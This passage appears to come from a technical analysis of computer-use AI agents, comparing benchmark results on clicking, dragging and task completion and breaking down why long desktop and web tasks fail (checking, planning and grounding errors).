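These labels suggest that the interface still causes more trouble than the paper's summary implies. Opus 4.7 had difficulty with the screen in almost half of its runs. The category is broad, though, and includes misreading a layout or missing visual feedback as well as clicking in the wrong place. GPT-5.5 had less trouble partly because it used the screen less. (GPT-5.5 also produced the labels, which people then checked.)

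Some apparent grounding errors are really timing errors. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so an agent can identify the close button correctly but click after it has moved. A separate grounding model could make this worse by adding another call before each click.

### Progress on 2,800 subgoals

OSWorld-Pro, the subgoal benchmark from Dong and others at NVIDIA, also measures how often each type of action makes progress. That rate doesn't directly measure missed clicks, because an accurate click on the wrong menu makes no progress either.

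| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard actions | Tasks with every subgoal completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
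| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

Clicking no longer looks like the main limit for the leading models. Opus 4.8 was much better at dragging than Opus 4.7 and somewhat better at clicking, but its task completion rate was only 1 percentage point higher. Gemini had the best dragging result but still finished well behind Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's results suggest the same thing. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on the pointing test ScreenSpot-Pro, where the best grounding model of mid-2025 scored 63.6%. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.8 points on that test but by only 6.9 points on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks.

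MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3 are exceptions. M3 often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window. But it scored 75.2% on the original OSWorld, which would be surprising for a model that clicks this badly. A mismatch between the coordinates it outputs and those the harness expects might partly explain the misses.

The progress figures are less reliable than the completion figures. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled every action, and its progress labels matched human labels much less closely than its completion labels did.

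### The causes of 122 failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues, a different team, examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the script had rejected correct work, and in seven the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

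*VeriCUA* (2026), which describes an automatic checker, found similar errors. The checker passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official script failed, and the script was wrong in about 18 of them.

Five of the 150 runs were unclear. For the remaining 122, which were genuine failures, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive error:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
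| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

Only nine failures (7.4%) were grounding errors in the narrow sense of choosing the wrong coordinates or control. In the largest group, 36 runs, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results.

This division may understate the role of grounding. If a click misses and the agent doesn't notice that it had no effect, the run is counted under checking. If all 36 runs had begun with a missed click, grounding would account for 45 of the 122 failures, or 37%, more than planning. That assumption is extreme, but the true share could be well above 7.4%. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately on causes, and most of the sample came from web benchmarks, not desktop ones.

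*EgoUseBench* (2026) shows that the balance depends on the task. In its ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of the failures examined occurred because the agent did not match the user's description or visual reference to the right item on a website. This is grounding in a broader sense, because the agent has to understand which item the user means before it can locate that item on the screen. A separate grounding model that sees only the screen and a short plan would probably not fix these failures.

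### What long tasks imply for the other explanations

The number of planning failures may be weak evidence for using a separate planner, because a separate planner could make some of the same mistakes. In the purchase-order task, the problem was an outdated plan. Agent S2's manager could have the same problem, since it revised its list only between subgoals.

A checker looks more promising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents in general, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs.

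A second model call may still check the wrong evidence. In 44 runs, a verifier approved faulty work, with errors ranging from invented facts to misunderstood instructions. In the vaccination task, recalculating the dates would have exposed the error, but confirming that the three bookings had succeeded would not have.

Repeated attempts are less attractive on tasks this long. At the June price for Opus 4.8, ten attempts would cost more than $700 per task. Simular reports that counting repeated runs raises Sai's partial score on OSWorld 2.1 from 77.3% to 79.4%, a fairly small gain.

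Heavy use of code doesn't clearly raise scores either. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces on 78% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 on 37%, yet their partial scores were almost the same. GPT-5.5 used only about a quarter as many output tokens as Opus 4.7. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of using code.

The harness affects how easily a model can use code. In the dinosaur game, Sai measured the speed of the obstacles and then ran a program that watched the screen and jumped. GPT-5.6 Sol took the same approach but had to type its program into a terminal through simulated keystrokes. Both passed, Sai in 23 model turns and Sol in 46.

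OSWorld-Pro gives some support to the training-data explanation. MiniMax M3 completed only 10.1% of its tasks on unfamiliar versions of Linux, compared with 40.2% of those on less common applications. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both, at 78.5% and 76.1%. Training also changed results between models of the same size, with Qwen 3.6 27B completing 10.2% of all tasks and Qwen 3.8 27B completing 32.1%.

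The Claude and GPT models now handle both planning and grounding well enough that any remaining interference between the two inside one network is unlikely to be the main reason they fail long tasks. However, none of these tests measures that interference.
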